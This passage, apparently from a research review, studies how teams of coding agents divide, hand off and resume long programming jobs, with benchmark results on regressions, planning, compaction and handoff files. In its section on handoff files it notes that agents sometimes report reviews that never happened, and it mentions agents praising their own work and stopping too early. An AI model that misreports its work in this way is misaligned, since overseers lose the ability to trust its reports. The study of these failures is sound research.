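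An earlier model had neglected parts of the same program in a similar way. In a 20-hour run on delta, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent failed 165 hidden tests that a team of agents passed. For 40 of those tests, the agent did not compare the relevant feature with the reference program until more than four hours had passed, and for another 21 it never made the comparison.

Progress can slow without a rework loop, because the tests that remain late in a run are usually the hardest, and it can pick up again. Lyu and colleagues stopped any run longer than eight hours once it gained less than 0.5% of the tests in two hours. This rule ended a run on solar, a compiler for the Solidity programming language, just as its score was rising again. Extra time also helps an agent that stopped too soon. On atlas, a database tool, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after an hour with 81.7% of the tests passing, and reached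 91.1% when the harness kept it going for four hours.

### Breaking finished work

A long run also gives an agent more chances to break something that already worked. *LoopsBench* measures this by saving copies of the agent's code as it works and running the tests for the units it should have finished by then. Once a test has passed, the benchmark reruns it on later copies and counts a failure as a regression. The regression rate is the fraction of these reruns that fail.

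In a comparison of six harnesses, the regression rate was 7.1% for Claude Code, 6.9% for GitHub Copilot and 4.8% for Codex. Three simpler open-source harnesses had rates between 0.2% and 2.5%, mostly because their agents had finished less and so had less to break. The worst result Li and colleagues mention is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved 11.6% of the tasks and had a regression rate of 16.6%.

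A long conversation can't be the whole cause. Li and colleagues also counted the checkpoints at which finished tests newly failed. The average was 0.34 per run with GPT-5.5 in Codex's goal mode, which resumes the work after each compaction, and 0.13 with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code's equivalent. The Ralph loop, which starts a fresh agent for whatever work remains, averaged 0.17 with Opus 4.7. These setups used different models, so we can't rank the methods from these numbers, but starting afresh didn't prevent regressions.

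Part of the cause is that agents write few tests to protect finished work. On *LoopsBench*, they wrote between 11 and 28 tests per task, depending on the harness, compared with 44 in the original projects. The agents could also read and rerun the tests that came with each unit. But they did not see the results of the benchmark's own checks, so an agent that never reran the old tests could not know it had broken something.

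In Lyu and colleagues' long single-agent runs, 15 of the 27 breaks with an identified cause came from changes to code that every input passes through. Usually the agent had added an error check that also rejected valid input for some other feature. On solar, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent leading a team added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break. Every import line in a Solidity program has one. The agent then ran 27 checks, which all passed because each used a one-line program.

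Code can also decay while its tests still pass. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the specification changed. The code was 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 open-source Python projects and twice as "eroded", meaning that more of its complexity was in a few large functions. The human-written projects deteriorated less often over their histories, and by less. No agent completed any of the 36 problems from start to finish, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. An agent that takes over such code with an empty conversation still has to work with the oversized functions.

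### Which weaknesses have faded

Context anxiety has faded the most, at least in Anthropic's models. Anthropic's engineers also removed other parts of their harness as the models improved. With Opus 4.5, they had the agent build one feature at a time and a separate agent grade each one. Opus 4.6 is better at finding information in long conversations and at catching its own mistakes, so they let the agent work without this division and moved the grading to the end. The grader had become unnecessary on tasks that the model already handled well alone, but it still caught real problems on harder ones, so self-praise is now a smaller problem but hasn't gone away.

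Newer models also tend to check their work for longer before they stop, though not consistently. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol worked for an average of 32 minutes before declaring itself finished, GPT-6 Sol for 19 minutes and GPT-6.1 Sol for 67 minutes.

Newer models still slow down late in long runs. GPT-6.1 Sol spent six hours on the delta task without passing another test, and Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, stayed at 74.8% on the same task for almost five of its eight hours. They also still break finished work, as Cuadron and Gupta's chains showed for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

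## Dividing the work by stage and by module

Giving part of a job to a new agent separates it from the old conversation, but someone has to decide how to divide the work. In a stage cut, different agents handle planning, implementation and verification. In a module cut, each agent writes and tests one part of the program, such as a subcommand or a library. Many pipelines combine the two. In the seqtk run, the main agent planned alone and then divided the implementation by module.

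Dividing work by stage requires a good written record between stages. The agent that writes the code doesn't see the conversation in which another agent planned it, so anything missing from the plan is lost, and any error in it looks like fact. Dividing work by module requires modules that depend little on one another. Where modules interact, the agents need an agreed interface, and one of them must be responsible for making it work.

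### Delegating one stage at a time

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* tested dividing the work by stage on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, with three runs of each setup. The orchestrator was a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that could launch up to five workers. Each worker saw only the assignment the orchestrator wrote for it, not the benchmark's task description, and its last message went back to the orchestrator as its report.

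The researchers varied which stage the orchestrator delegated. In the planning setup, workers ran the reference program and reported how it behaved, and the orchestrator then wrote and tested the new program. In the implementation setup, workers wrote code to the orchestrator's plan. In the verification setup, workers tested code the orchestrator had written. A fourth setup used workers at all three stages. The baseline was a single Sol agent with the same instructions to plan, implement and verify.

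To compare setups with different costs, the researchers measured efficiency as the gain in score per extra dollar:

η = (*R* − *R*ₛₒₗₒ) / (*C* − *C*ₛₒₗₒ)

Here *R* is the average score on the hidden tests, from 0 to 1, and *C* is the total cost of all 200 tasks. They report η in points per $100, where a point is 0.01 of the score. The table shows the runs in which the orchestrator waited for its workers. Luna is the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, at roughly a twentieth of Sol's price per token.

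| Stage given to workers | Score, Sol workers | Cost per task | η, points per $100 | Score, Luna workers | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single Sol agent) | 0.577 | $0.38 | – | 0.577 | $0.38 |
| Planning | 0.634 | $1.12 | 3.8 | 0.601 | $0.40 |
| Implementation | 0.596 | $0.78 | 2.4 | 0.564 | $0.43 |
| Verification | 0.600 | $1.07 | 1.7 | 0.587 | $0.44 |
| All three | 0.631 | $2.29 | 1.4 | 0.569 | $0.52 |

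With Sol workers, delegating only the planning scored as well as delegating at every stage, at half the cost. Across the 200 tasks, the orchestrator in the full setup gave out about 790 assignments before the team wrote any code and about 830 afterwards. In the planning-only setup it gave out 674, all before the first edit. The later assignments in the full setup do not seem to have improved the score.

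This result is less general than it looks. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model, delegating all three stages scored 0.536 and delegating planning scored 0.509, though delegating all three cost more than twice as much. Claude Opus 4.7 started fewer than one worker per task on average when told to delegate planning, so its runs are weak evidence about planners. The instructions also did not fully separate the stages. In the verification setup, 55% of the assignments went out while the team was still editing code.

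A single agent can also divide its own work into stages, and this raised the score more per dollar than adding Sol workers at any stage. A lone Sol agent scored 0.521 at $0.24 per task without instructions to plan, implement and verify. Adding the instructions raised its score by 5.6 points for an extra 14 cents per task, or about 20 points per $100.

### Cheap planners and larger teams

Luna workers improved the score as planners but lowered it as implementers. In runs where the orchestrator kept working while its workers ran, Sol planners raised the score from 0.577 to 0.636, and Luna planners raised it to 0.605. Luna planners achieved 47.5% of the Sol planners' gain for 13.9% of the added cost. With Luna implementers, the team scored lower than a Sol agent working alone and cost more.

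This is probably because the orchestrator can check or ignore a planner's report, whereas an implementer's code goes into the program unless the orchestrator rewrites it. The direction of the result is much more certain than the exact efficiency of cheap planners. The researchers calculated 51 points per $100 for the runs in the table, but those planners added only about two cents per task, and dividing by such a small cost exaggerates any difference. When the orchestrator kept working alongside its planners, the figure was about 12 points per $100.

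Cheap planners didn't make up for a weak orchestrator. Teams with Luna planners scored 0.425 under a Luna orchestrator, 0.516 under Terra and 0.605 under Sol. The team with the Terra orchestrator still scored well below a single Sol agent.

The researchers then fixed the team size at 2, 4, 8 or 16 Luna workers under a Sol orchestrator, with one run per setup. Planning teams kept improving as they grew, gaining 2.2 points between two workers and sixteen. The team with sixteen planners came within 1.4 points of a team of about five Sol agents, at 70% lower cost. Implementation and verification teams improved only up to four workers. From four workers to sixteen, their scores fell by 1.5 and 1.1 points respectively, which could be due to chance.

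Implementers almost never wrote to the same file, so conflicting edits can't explain the plateau. Judging from the run records, extra planners brought in new information and extra implementers didn't. Each planner ran the reference program about seven times regardless of team size, so a team of two made 15 runs in total and a team of sixteen made 109. Implementers ran it about once each. As their number grew from two to sixteen, the average assignment shrank from 1,400 characters to 400, and the share of code edits made by Luna, the weaker model, rose from 54% to 85%. The orchestrator didn't check the code more carefully as this share grew. Its final check used five or six runs of the reference program whether it was combining two modules or sixteen.

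Each verifier also ran the reference program less often in larger teams, 8.1 times in a team of two and 4.7 times in a team of sixteen. The orchestrator made the most edits in response to verifiers' reports when there were four verifiers.

### When the task supplies the plan

Planning probably mattered so much on ProgramBench because agents there have to discover what the program does before they can write it. Commit0 agents start with the library's skeleton and its tests. On Commit0's 16 small libraries, implementation was the best single stage to delegate in eight of ten settings, and planning was never clearly the best. This evidence is weak because each setup was run only once and a Sol agent already passes every test on 12 of the 16 tasks. But the explanation is plausible, since the skeleton already serves as a plan and leaves many functions that agents can write separately.

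By the same reasoning, extra agents in a real project are probably most useful for investigating if the team doesn't yet know how the software should behave, as when replacing a poorly documented old system. If the design is settled, as when porting a library function by function, they are probably most useful for writing code.

### How detailed a plan should be

None of these experiments varied the level of detail alone, but they do suggest where detail is useful. The orchestrator's instructions in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* require every implementation assignment to include:

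- the behavior to implement and the evidence for it
- the files the worker owns, and the files it must not change
- the interfaces that must stay compatible with other parts
- the tests to run and the results to report

The orchestrator also has to settle the shared interfaces before it assigns any code, so that workers don't invent incompatible ones. All of this concerns how one worker's part connects to the rest. In seqtk, the worker that writes the sampling subcommand needs to know how to call the shared file reader and which file to write. It doesn't need step-by-step instructions for sampling, because it can run the original program and check the output.

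A plan can also be too detailed. Anthropic's engineers limited their planner to the product and its high-level design, because a wrong technical detail in the plan would carry over into the code.

A precise interface in the plan also doesn't guarantee that the code will match it. In *When Parallelism Pays Off*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) had a model draw up a blueprint that listed each file's classes, imports, and functions with their parameter types. When one agent per file then wrote all the files at the same time, the files often violated the types in the shared blueprint. An agent that starts after the files it depends on are written can read the real code instead of a description.

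### How an early mistake spreads

A mistake in one module usually damages only that module, whereas a mistake in the plan can reach every worker.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *BOAD*, saw the benefits and dangers of a stage cut on a smaller scale, in bug fixing. BOAD is a method for finding helpers for an orchestrator automatically. A model writes candidate helpers, such as one that locates the faulty code. In each round, three of them work with an orchestrator on a few sample issues, and an AI judge decides whether each one helped. The method then picks the candidates with the highest value of

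average helpfulness + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of the round and *n* is how often the candidate has been tried. The second term is large for candidates with few trials, so the search doesn't settle too early on one that was merely lucky.

On SWE-bench Live, a set of 300 recent issues, the open model Seed-OSS-36B solved 12.3% alone and 20.0% with the two best helpers. Rewriting the single agent's prompt, without adding helpers, raised its score to 16.3%, so about half the gain could have come from better instructions. Teams with one, three, four and five helpers solved between 41 and about 50 issues, compared with 60 for two helpers. These differences are small, and chance may explain some of them. On SWE-bench Verified, hand-designed helpers modeled on earlier systems scored 47.4%, compared with 49.8% for the single agent.

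Xu and colleagues also read the runs in which the single agent and the team had different outcomes. The single agent often wrote very long patches that included new tests and changes unrelated to the bug. The team located the fault before editing and wrote short patches in the right place. It also did better on bugs that needed changes in several places, because a helper had first searched the project thoroughly. In a minority of cases, though, the team failed where the single agent succeeded. The helper had named the wrong lines or misread the issue, the orchestrator accepted its report, and every later step relied on it. Separating localisation from editing therefore gives smaller patches, but the result depends on the helper's report. Xu and colleagues suggest having a second agent locate the fault independently and comparing the two answers.

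In a larger program, one early fault can also hide correct later work. Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, had teams of agents build ten web applications from university software courses, and an automated grader tested the running sites. About 11% of the 1,440 failed checks failed because something they depended on was broken. If login doesn't work, for example, the grader can't test sending a message. In one run, one such fault blocked 14 later checks, some of which may have covered working code.

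### The structure of code that teams write

Lyu and colleagues compared code from long single-agent runs with code from teams whose orchestrator had instructions to give each worker its own module. The table shows medians over three hard ProgramBench tasks (delta, solar and the CSS minifier lightningcss) at equal cost. A function's complexity is one plus its number of branches.

| | One GPT-5.6 Sol agent | GPT-5.6 Sol team | One GPT-6.1 Sol agent | GPT-6.1 Sol team | Original program |
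|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1 | 20 | 21 | 26 | 99 |
| Lines of code | 4,193 | 11,418 | 8,341 | 16,130 | 27,030 |
| Mean function length, lines | 33 | 24 | 30 | 21 | 18 |
| Mean complexity per function | 25.6 | 16.0 | 17.6 | 13.2 | 4.5 |

Teams wrote more files and shorter, simpler functions, but their code was still structured very differently from the original programs. Single agents using the newer model also divided their code much more than those using the older model.

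It is less clear whether this structure raises the score. On delta, the only one of the three tasks the team clearly won, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team spread its code over 22 files. On lightningcss, the same model working alone also wrote one file, but it finished about level with the team. Lyu and colleagues also told a single agent on delta to divide its code into modules and test each one. That instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours, so most of the lead came from something else about the team.

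Dividing the work into modules didn't stop the teams from breaking their own code. As in the long single-agent runs, most breaks came from changes to code that every input passes through. These coupling breaks made up 15 of the 22 breaks with a known cause, a somewhat higher share than for single agents. The agent ran its own tests after 14 of those 15 edits, but none of the tests used an input that the edited code now rejected. Two of the 30 long team runs ended with a program that didn't build at all, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs.

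Even so, the team failed more tests because of features it never got working than because of features it broke. On solar, the GPT-5.6 Sol team failed 434 tests that the single agent passed. The orchestrator had broken 138 of them with its own edits, and the other 296 had never passed.

### Interfaces that no agent owns

Lyu and colleagues ran an extra task, rebuilding the interpreter for the Lua programming language, which shows how a sensible division of work can still leave a gap. The orchestrator wrote the core of the interpreter and gave each of Lua's nine standard libraries to a different worker. This division seems clean because Lua's manual describes the libraries separately.

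However, two of the libraries depend on the core. The coroutine library lets a program pause a function and resume it later, and the debug library lets a program inspect the functions that are currently running. Both need access to the call stack, the interpreter's record of which functions are in progress, but no agent on the team provided it. The single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of them needed this access. The team's libraries passed a few tests that the single agent failed, but the team scored lower overall. Each setup was run only once, so the results show how this failure happens but not how common it is.

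An orchestrator could look for such gaps before it starts any workers. For each part, it could list what that part needs from the others, assign an agent to provide it, and write a test that runs the parts together. For Lua, a three-line program that pauses and resumes a function would have exposed the missing access.

Ren and colleagues' web applications show the same problem with the work divided differently. Some teams divided it by technical layer, with separate agents for the server and the pages users see. Others divided it by feature, so that one agent wrote everything needed to, say, approve a new user: the stored data, the server call, the page and the permission check. When a layered team failed a check on approving users, no agent was responsible for the whole feature. After three rounds of grading and repair, feature teams averaged 80 out of 100 across three models and layered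 teams averaged 75. The gap was widest, at 82 to 57, on an asset-management system in which a single operation has to change stored data, respect the boundaries between companies and write to an audit log.

The same study also compared dividing the work by module with dividing it by stage, where an architect, a server developer, a page developer and a tester worked in turn. After the first round, the stage pipeline scored 52, and teams divided by feature scored 33. Detailed feedback from the grader let the feature teams catch up, and by the third round they scored 80 to the pipeline's 81. Most of these scores come from a single run per project, so small differences between them mean little.

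### Dividing a program along its dependencies

Yang and colleagues' system, Co-Coder, calculates how to divide the work rather than leaving that to an orchestrator's judgment. It treats the program as a graph in which each file is a point, with a weight *w* for the time an agent needs to write it, and each dependency is an arrow, with a weight *c* for how much the two files share. Co-Coder uses the blueprint to estimate *w* from the number of classes and functions in a file, and *c* from the names that two files have in common, counting a name more heavily in the file that defines it.

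A division *P* of the files among agents then has a cost

*T*(*P*) = *W*(*P*) + *α* *C*(*P*)

*W* is the length of the longest chain of files that must be written one after another, either because one depends on the other or because the same agent writes both. *C* is the total weight of the dependencies that cross from one agent to another, and *α* sets how much time each crossing adds. Adding agents usually shortens *W* and increases *C*.

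Suppose a file of shared definitions takes 2 minutes to write, and a parser and a printer that both depend on it take 6 minutes each. One agent needs 14 minutes. With three agents, one per file, the longest chain is 8 minutes, but two dependencies cross between agents. If one agent writes the definitions and the parser and a second writes the printer, the longest chain is still 8 minutes, but only one dependency crosses. Two agents are therefore always better than three here, and they beat a single agent as long as a crossing adds less than 6 minutes.

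Real projects have far too many possible divisions to compare them all, so Co-Coder uses a shortcut:

1. It sets aside the hubs. A file that many others import, such as a list of constants, gets its own agent, because whichever group it joined, most of its dependencies would still cross a boundary. The files that import many others, such as the main program, all go to one agent that joins the parts together.
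2. It groups the remaining files with Infomap, an algorithm that imagines a walker moving at random along the dependencies, more often along the strong ones. Files among which the walker tends to stay for a long time form a group.
3. It takes a file out of its group and gives it to a separate agent if no other file in the group depends on it and it could be written at the same time as another member. This pays off when writing the file takes longer than the extra crossing costs.

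Each agent then writes a file as soon as everything that file depends on is finished.

Yang and colleagues compared this with three alternatives on 28 small Python projects. They used GPT-5 mini, which is older and weaker than the models in the other experiments. The table shows results for the 18 larger projects, which average about 2,400 lines.

| Division of the work | Tests passed | Time | Cost per project |
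|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes everything | 20.1% | 46 min | $1.03 |
| One agent per file, all at once | 23.3% | 30 min | $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent teams | 16.3% | 11 min | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 34.1% | 22 min | $0.67 |

Co-Coder was better than the single agent on all three measures, and the pattern was similar on the ten smaller projects. The comparison does not show how much of this came from the grouping, because the one-agent-per-file setup also lacked the rule that a file must wait for its dependencies. That rule may explain much of the improvement, since files written at the same time often didn't fit together. The comparison with Claude Code is also weak, because the product was running another company's model.

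Co-Coder's advantage over the single agent was largest on projects with many dependencies per file. This trend must have a limit, because if almost every file depends on almost every other, the algorithm puts them all in one group and a single agent writes the whole program.

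## Context isolation and the handoff between agents

Once an orchestrator has divided the work, it has to decide how much each agent should know about the rest. An agent that starts with an empty conversation has no old logs or abandoned attempts to distract it, and it can judge existing code without having argued for it earlier. But it doesn't know about decisions that earlier agents never wrote down, and it may spend many steps rediscovering what they learned. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how long the old conversation is, which model produced it, and how much of the important information is in files.

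### Three kinds of isolation

Developers use "isolation" for three different things, and a pipeline can have any of them without the others.

| What the harness separates | What the agent lacks | Possible benefit | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Earlier messages, logs and reasoning | Less distraction, cheaper turns | Lost decisions, repeated exploration |
| The view of the task | Part of the specification, the plan or other agents' reasoning | Focus on one part, or an independent judgment | A misunderstood assignment |
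| The files | Other agents' unfinished edits | Agents don't overwrite each other's work | Merging the copies later |

In Codex, a worker has its own conversation but edits the same files as the main agent. Lyu and colleagues note that a worker can also start from a copy of its parent's conversation, which makes it a separate agent with no context isolation. Git worktrees give each agent its own copy of the project, but they separate only the files.

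Starting an agent with an empty conversation doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. If the previous agent wrote in a note that the parser is finished, a new agent that reads the note may well believe it. The harness has to restrict what the new agent sees to get an independent judgment, for example by giving a reviewer the changed code without the author's explanation. An agent started only because the previous conversation grew too long should still be able to read everything on disk.

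### Compaction and context reset

Compaction and context reset both shorten a conversation. In compaction, the same agent carries on:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the conversation until they reach a threshold.
2. It asks a model to summarize the conversation so far.
3. It replaces the old messages with the summary, usually keeping the standing instructions, the task and the last few turns.
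4. The agent takes its next step from there.

In a context reset, a new agent takes over:

1. The old agent writes down the state of the work in a file and saves its code.
2. The harness ends the session and starts another with an empty conversation.
3. The new agent reads the file, looks at the code and runs the build and the tests.
4. It chooses the next step itself.

Compaction needs no preparation, but the agent continues with whatever assumptions reached the summary. A reset removes those assumptions, but it complicates the harness, uses extra tokens, adds a delay, and works only if the handoff file is good enough. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the resets that kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early had become "dead weight" with Claude Opus 4.5. A reset added to compensate for one model's weakness is therefore worth retesting when the model changes.

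Both methods discard text before it is clear whether a later step will need it. Anthropic's hosted agent service therefore keeps a complete log of the session outside the context window, and the agent can fetch any part of it, such as the events just before a particular edit. This helps only if the agent detects that something is missing.

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, argue that summaries make this less likely. If a summary is mostly right, the model assumes it already knows what is in a file and doesn't open the file again. Later summaries also cover earlier ones, so distortions build up. Their alternative shortens the conversation without rewriting any of it. When the conversation reaches a set size, the harness follows fixed rules:

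- Keep the standing instructions, the task and the most recent turns in full.
- Keep tool results of up to 500 characters and delete longer ones.
- Reduce each tool call to its name and main arguments.
- Cut each passage of the agent's reasoning to 300 characters.
- Delete whatever remains from the previous compaction.

Tool calls and their results made up 84% of the tokens in the runs that Nguyen and colleagues examined, so these rules remove most of the conversation. The agent can see that it opened a file, but it has to reopen the file to learn what was in it. A fact that exists only in the conversation disappears after two compactions.

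On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kimi K2.6 solved 59.2% of the tasks with its full context window, at $0.40 per task. When the harness limited the conversation to 16,000 tokens, the model solved 55.5% with summaries, at $0.26 per task, and 61.4% with excerpts, at $0.19. GLM 5.3 Flash in Claude Code solved 76.7% with excerpts and 71.0% with the product's own summaries, at the same average peak length. Scores varied by up to about four points between repeated runs, so the advantage of excerpts over summaries is clearer than their advantage over the full window. Most of these tasks are much shorter than building a program, where a forgotten design decision could do more damage.

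### What a handoff file contains

After a reset, the next agent knows only what is on disk, so the handoff file has to supply whatever the code doesn't show. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends describing what is true now and leaving out the story of how it came about. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested notes with fixed fields, such as the files changed and the evidence that the code works. Together, their advice suggests a file with these entries:

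- what works, with the command that shows it and the result
- the remaining work, in the order the next agent should do it
- any open decision that blocks progress
- approaches already rejected, and the evidence against them
- the files changed most recently, and any scratch files the next agent can ignore
- anything uncertain, including changes that the next agent may have to undo
- the next check to run, and what it would prove if it passed

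For the seqtk task, the entry "sampling matches the original on 40 inputs but fails when the user sets a random seed" gives the next agent a place to start, whereas "sampling is nearly done" would be useless.

The handbook also gives a simple test, in which you start a clean session with only the file and ask what is done and how we know, which decision is blocking progress, and what the next check would prove. If you have to supply part of an answer, the file is missing an entry.

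The harness can fill in some entries itself. KC and Budathoki took the changed files and the latest test command directly from the logs. This is safer than relying on the agent's account, because agents sometimes report reviews that never happened.

A handoff can also be spread over several files. In a pattern that Anthropic published in November 2025, an initial agent turns a short request into files that outlast the session, including a feature list, *feature_list.json*, according to AI Engineer (2026), a conference site. Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner quoted in InfoQ (2026), credits the approach's success to such lists, enforced tests, a saved version after each piece of progress, and a startup script that gives every session a working program. In a later harness, Anthropic had the coding agent and the grading agent agree in writing, before each feature, on what "done" would mean. One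 of these agreements had 27 criteria.

### What the old conversation is worth

KC and Budathoki measured how much a handoff helps by interrupting Qwen3.6-27B at up to three points in each of 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks, such as after its first edit. A second agent, one of three open models with 24 to 31 billion parameters, then continued from the same files. Besides the files, it received nothing, the full record of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or the structured notes.

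Giving the second agent any form of history cut the median number of actions and results in its run by 20% to 59% and the number of tokens it read by 42% to 63%. The effect on success was smaller. When Qwen took over from itself, it solved 46% of the tasks with the files alone and 51% to 53% with some form of history. Structured notes did about as well as free-form summaries. The full record helped success the most, but it was almost nine times as long as the notes. Agents without any history needed the most steps when the first agent had just responded to a failed test, because the files don't show what failed.

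These were short jobs, and a full record came to only about 20,000 tokens. On a long job, keeping the conversation costs much more. Suppose it has reached 200,000 tokens. At the list prices that Lyu and colleagues give for GPT-5.6 Sol, rereading it costs $0.08 per turn, even from the cache. Suppose also that a fresh agent needs 30 turns to explore the project, writes 300 tokens in each, and ends up with a conversation of 40,000 tokens. That costs about $0.58, of which $0.16 is for reading new text, $0.24 for rereading and $0.18 for writing. Each later turn costs about $0.064 less than in the old conversation, so the savings cover the cost of exploring after about nine more turns. Repeated exploration is therefore a modest expense on a long job. The greater danger is losing information that exploration can't recover, such as a reason that nobody wrote down.

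Whether the history improves the result depends on which model produced it. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson et al., 2026) switched models partway through SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the new model always kept the edited files. The table shows the percentage solved, averaged over seven switching points. It covers only tasks that the first model had not finished before the switch, so the results for a model working alone differ between columns.

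| What the new model received besides the files | Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | Luna to Sol | Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| A summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Nothing | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| *Weaker model alone* | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| *Stronger model alone* | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

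The stronger models did better without the weaker models' conversations, by 3 points for Opus and 12 for Sol. They still solved fewer tasks than they would have alone, so the weaker models' edits probably misled them too. The weaker models, by contrast, did 5 to 6 points better with the stronger models' conversations. For Claude, continuing from the full conversation also cost more, at $1.61 per task compared with $0.90 for discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus.

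This suggests that a strong orchestrator should share a lot of its reasoning with cheap workers, and that the workers should send back only short reports. However, Ganz and colleagues tested one agent taking over bug fixes from another, so the result may not fully apply to delegation.

### Continuing or starting afresh

Lyu and colleagues extended their comparison of resumed and empty conversations well past the first hour, on three tasks (delta, lightningcss and solar) with two models. One run resumed the old conversation and relied on automatic compaction. The other cleared the conversation every three hours, for up to 12 hours, and started a new session on the same files each time.

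With GPT-5.6 Sol, the chain's lead over the first hour was only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, while two runs of the same setup could easily differ by 3 to 8 points. A single lead that small is weak evidence, but the chain led in all six comparisons, which would happen only once in 64 times if each were a coin toss.

The chain finished clearly ahead in only one of the six comparisons, GPT-6.1 Sol on delta. Two chains passed 91.7% and 89.3% of the tests, while the agent that kept its conversation had passed 82.5% at the same total cost. The final scores were close in the other five comparisons.

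Lyu and colleagues also gave the same code to a new team, in which an orchestrator could run up to 20 workers. The team improved the code sooner but spent money much faster. The table shows the number of tests passed with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Task | At the start | After the chain (two runs) | New team at the chain's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| delta (949 tests) | 709 | 734 and 752 | 765 |
| lightningcss (2,828 tests) | 2,140 | 2,282 and 2,307 | 2,230 |
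| solar (1,978 tests) | 1,314 | 1,407 and 1,424 | 1,434 |

The average gap between the chains and the team was at most 2.3 points in either direction, within the variation between runs. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the team was about 1.5 points behind the chain at equal cost. So once a single agent has stalled, clearing its conversation helps about as much per dollar as bringing in a team.

Starting a fresh conversation doesn't fix every problem. On delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, single agents, whether resumed or fresh, all finished at least 5.5 points behind a team that had built the program from the beginning at the same cost. The fresh agents inherited the original single agent's one-file program, which probably held them back.

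*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on optimization problems in which a judge scores every program an agent proposes. After progress had stalled on a programming-contest problem, each agent made 30 more proposals. Some agents kept everything, while the others kept only the best program so far, without the conversation, the earlier programs or their scores.

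With a single agent, continuing raised the best score by 1.4% and forgetting raised it by 4.5%. With a team of four agents that could read one another's programs, the gains were 1.9% and 9.2%. Forgetting cost 51% to 62% as much as continuing. This comparison covers one problem with three runs per setup, and the team's gain varied widely between runs. But on all four problems in the study, teams that forgot periodically beat single agents and separate parallel agents with the same budget.

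Agents with long histories had become cautious. Over the ten proposals after some agents started afresh, the median edit was 40 lines for those agents and 6 for the ones that continued. On a problem about speeding up a small program, single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything, almost always after stating that they could not improve further. One agent stated that it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 clock cycles but later got down to 1,644. A team of agents that periodically forgot their history reached 1,077.

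These gains seem to conflict with the advice to list rejected approaches in the handoff file, but the two are compatible if the file records what an agent tried and what happened, and leaves the next agent free to try again. One agent in the study turned down a promising design without testing it, first because of a mistaken estimate and later because the design looked too risky. If a handoff file had passed on that decision, the next agent would probably have avoided the design too. A measured failure can also mislead. In another run, a fresh agent's new design took 1,409 cycles, compared with 1,201 for the best program, but it reached 1,136 after the agent borrowed a trick from a teammate. The file should be firmer about approaches that a person has ruled out for reasons no test would reveal.

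### Cognition's case against isolation

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, set out its objections to dividing work among isolated agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, June 2025). The objections rest on two principles: agents should share context, including the full record of one another's work, and actions carry implicit decisions, so agents that act separately will make conflicting decisions.

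In Yan's example, agents build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. An orchestrator asks one worker to make the moving background and pipes and another to make the bird. The first worker misunderstands and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that doesn't move like the original.

Copying the user's request to both workers helps only partly, because the request may have taken shape over a long conversation, and the orchestrator may have learned important details from the files. Giving both workers the orchestrator's whole record would make clear what the game is, but they would still work at the same time without seeing each other's choices, so the bird and the background may end up in different styles. Their numbers can also be incompatible. If one worker makes each flap lift a 40-pixel bird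 by 100 pixels, and the other leaves 120 pixels between the upper and lower pipes, flapping in that gap will usually send the bird into the upper pipe, although both parts work as intended.

Yan's solution was a single agent that does everything in sequence. For jobs that outgrow the context window, a separate model would compress the history into its key details, events and decisions. Yan warned that this compression is hard to get right, and Cognition had trained a small model to do it.

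The essay reports no measurements, but the problem it describes also affected the team whose Lua libraries needed access that the interpreter's core didn't provide. A plan can settle shared decisions such as the height of the gaps, but not those that nobody foresees. Sharing everything also has drawbacks, as the results with weaker models' conversations show.

In April 2026, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) revised this position. Yan still advised against having several agents write code in parallel, but reported that Cognition had succeeded with arrangements in which one agent writes and others contribute advice or information. How much context a helper should get depends on its job. A reviewer works best with none of the author's conversation. A stronger model that the main agent consults when it is stuck should get the whole conversation, because the main agent may not know which details matter.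 If the main agent hasn't read an important file, the adviser should tell it to read the file and ask again.

This kind of advice worked well between strong models from different companies. It worked poorly when Cognition's own weaker model, SWE-1.5, was the main agent, because it often failed to identify when it needed help or what to request.

Devin can also manage other Devins on larger jobs, which brings back some of the problems of isolation. The managers had little context on the code but gave overly detailed instructions, written as if the other agents had the same context they did. By default, agents didn't pass on discoveries that were important to the others. Cognition had to work on each problem separately, and Yan still lists the last one as unsolved.

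### Workers that keep their knowledge

A worker can also keep its conversation between calls, so it remembers the orchestrator's first question when it receives the second. Codex allows this by letting the main agent send more work to a worker that has already reported back.

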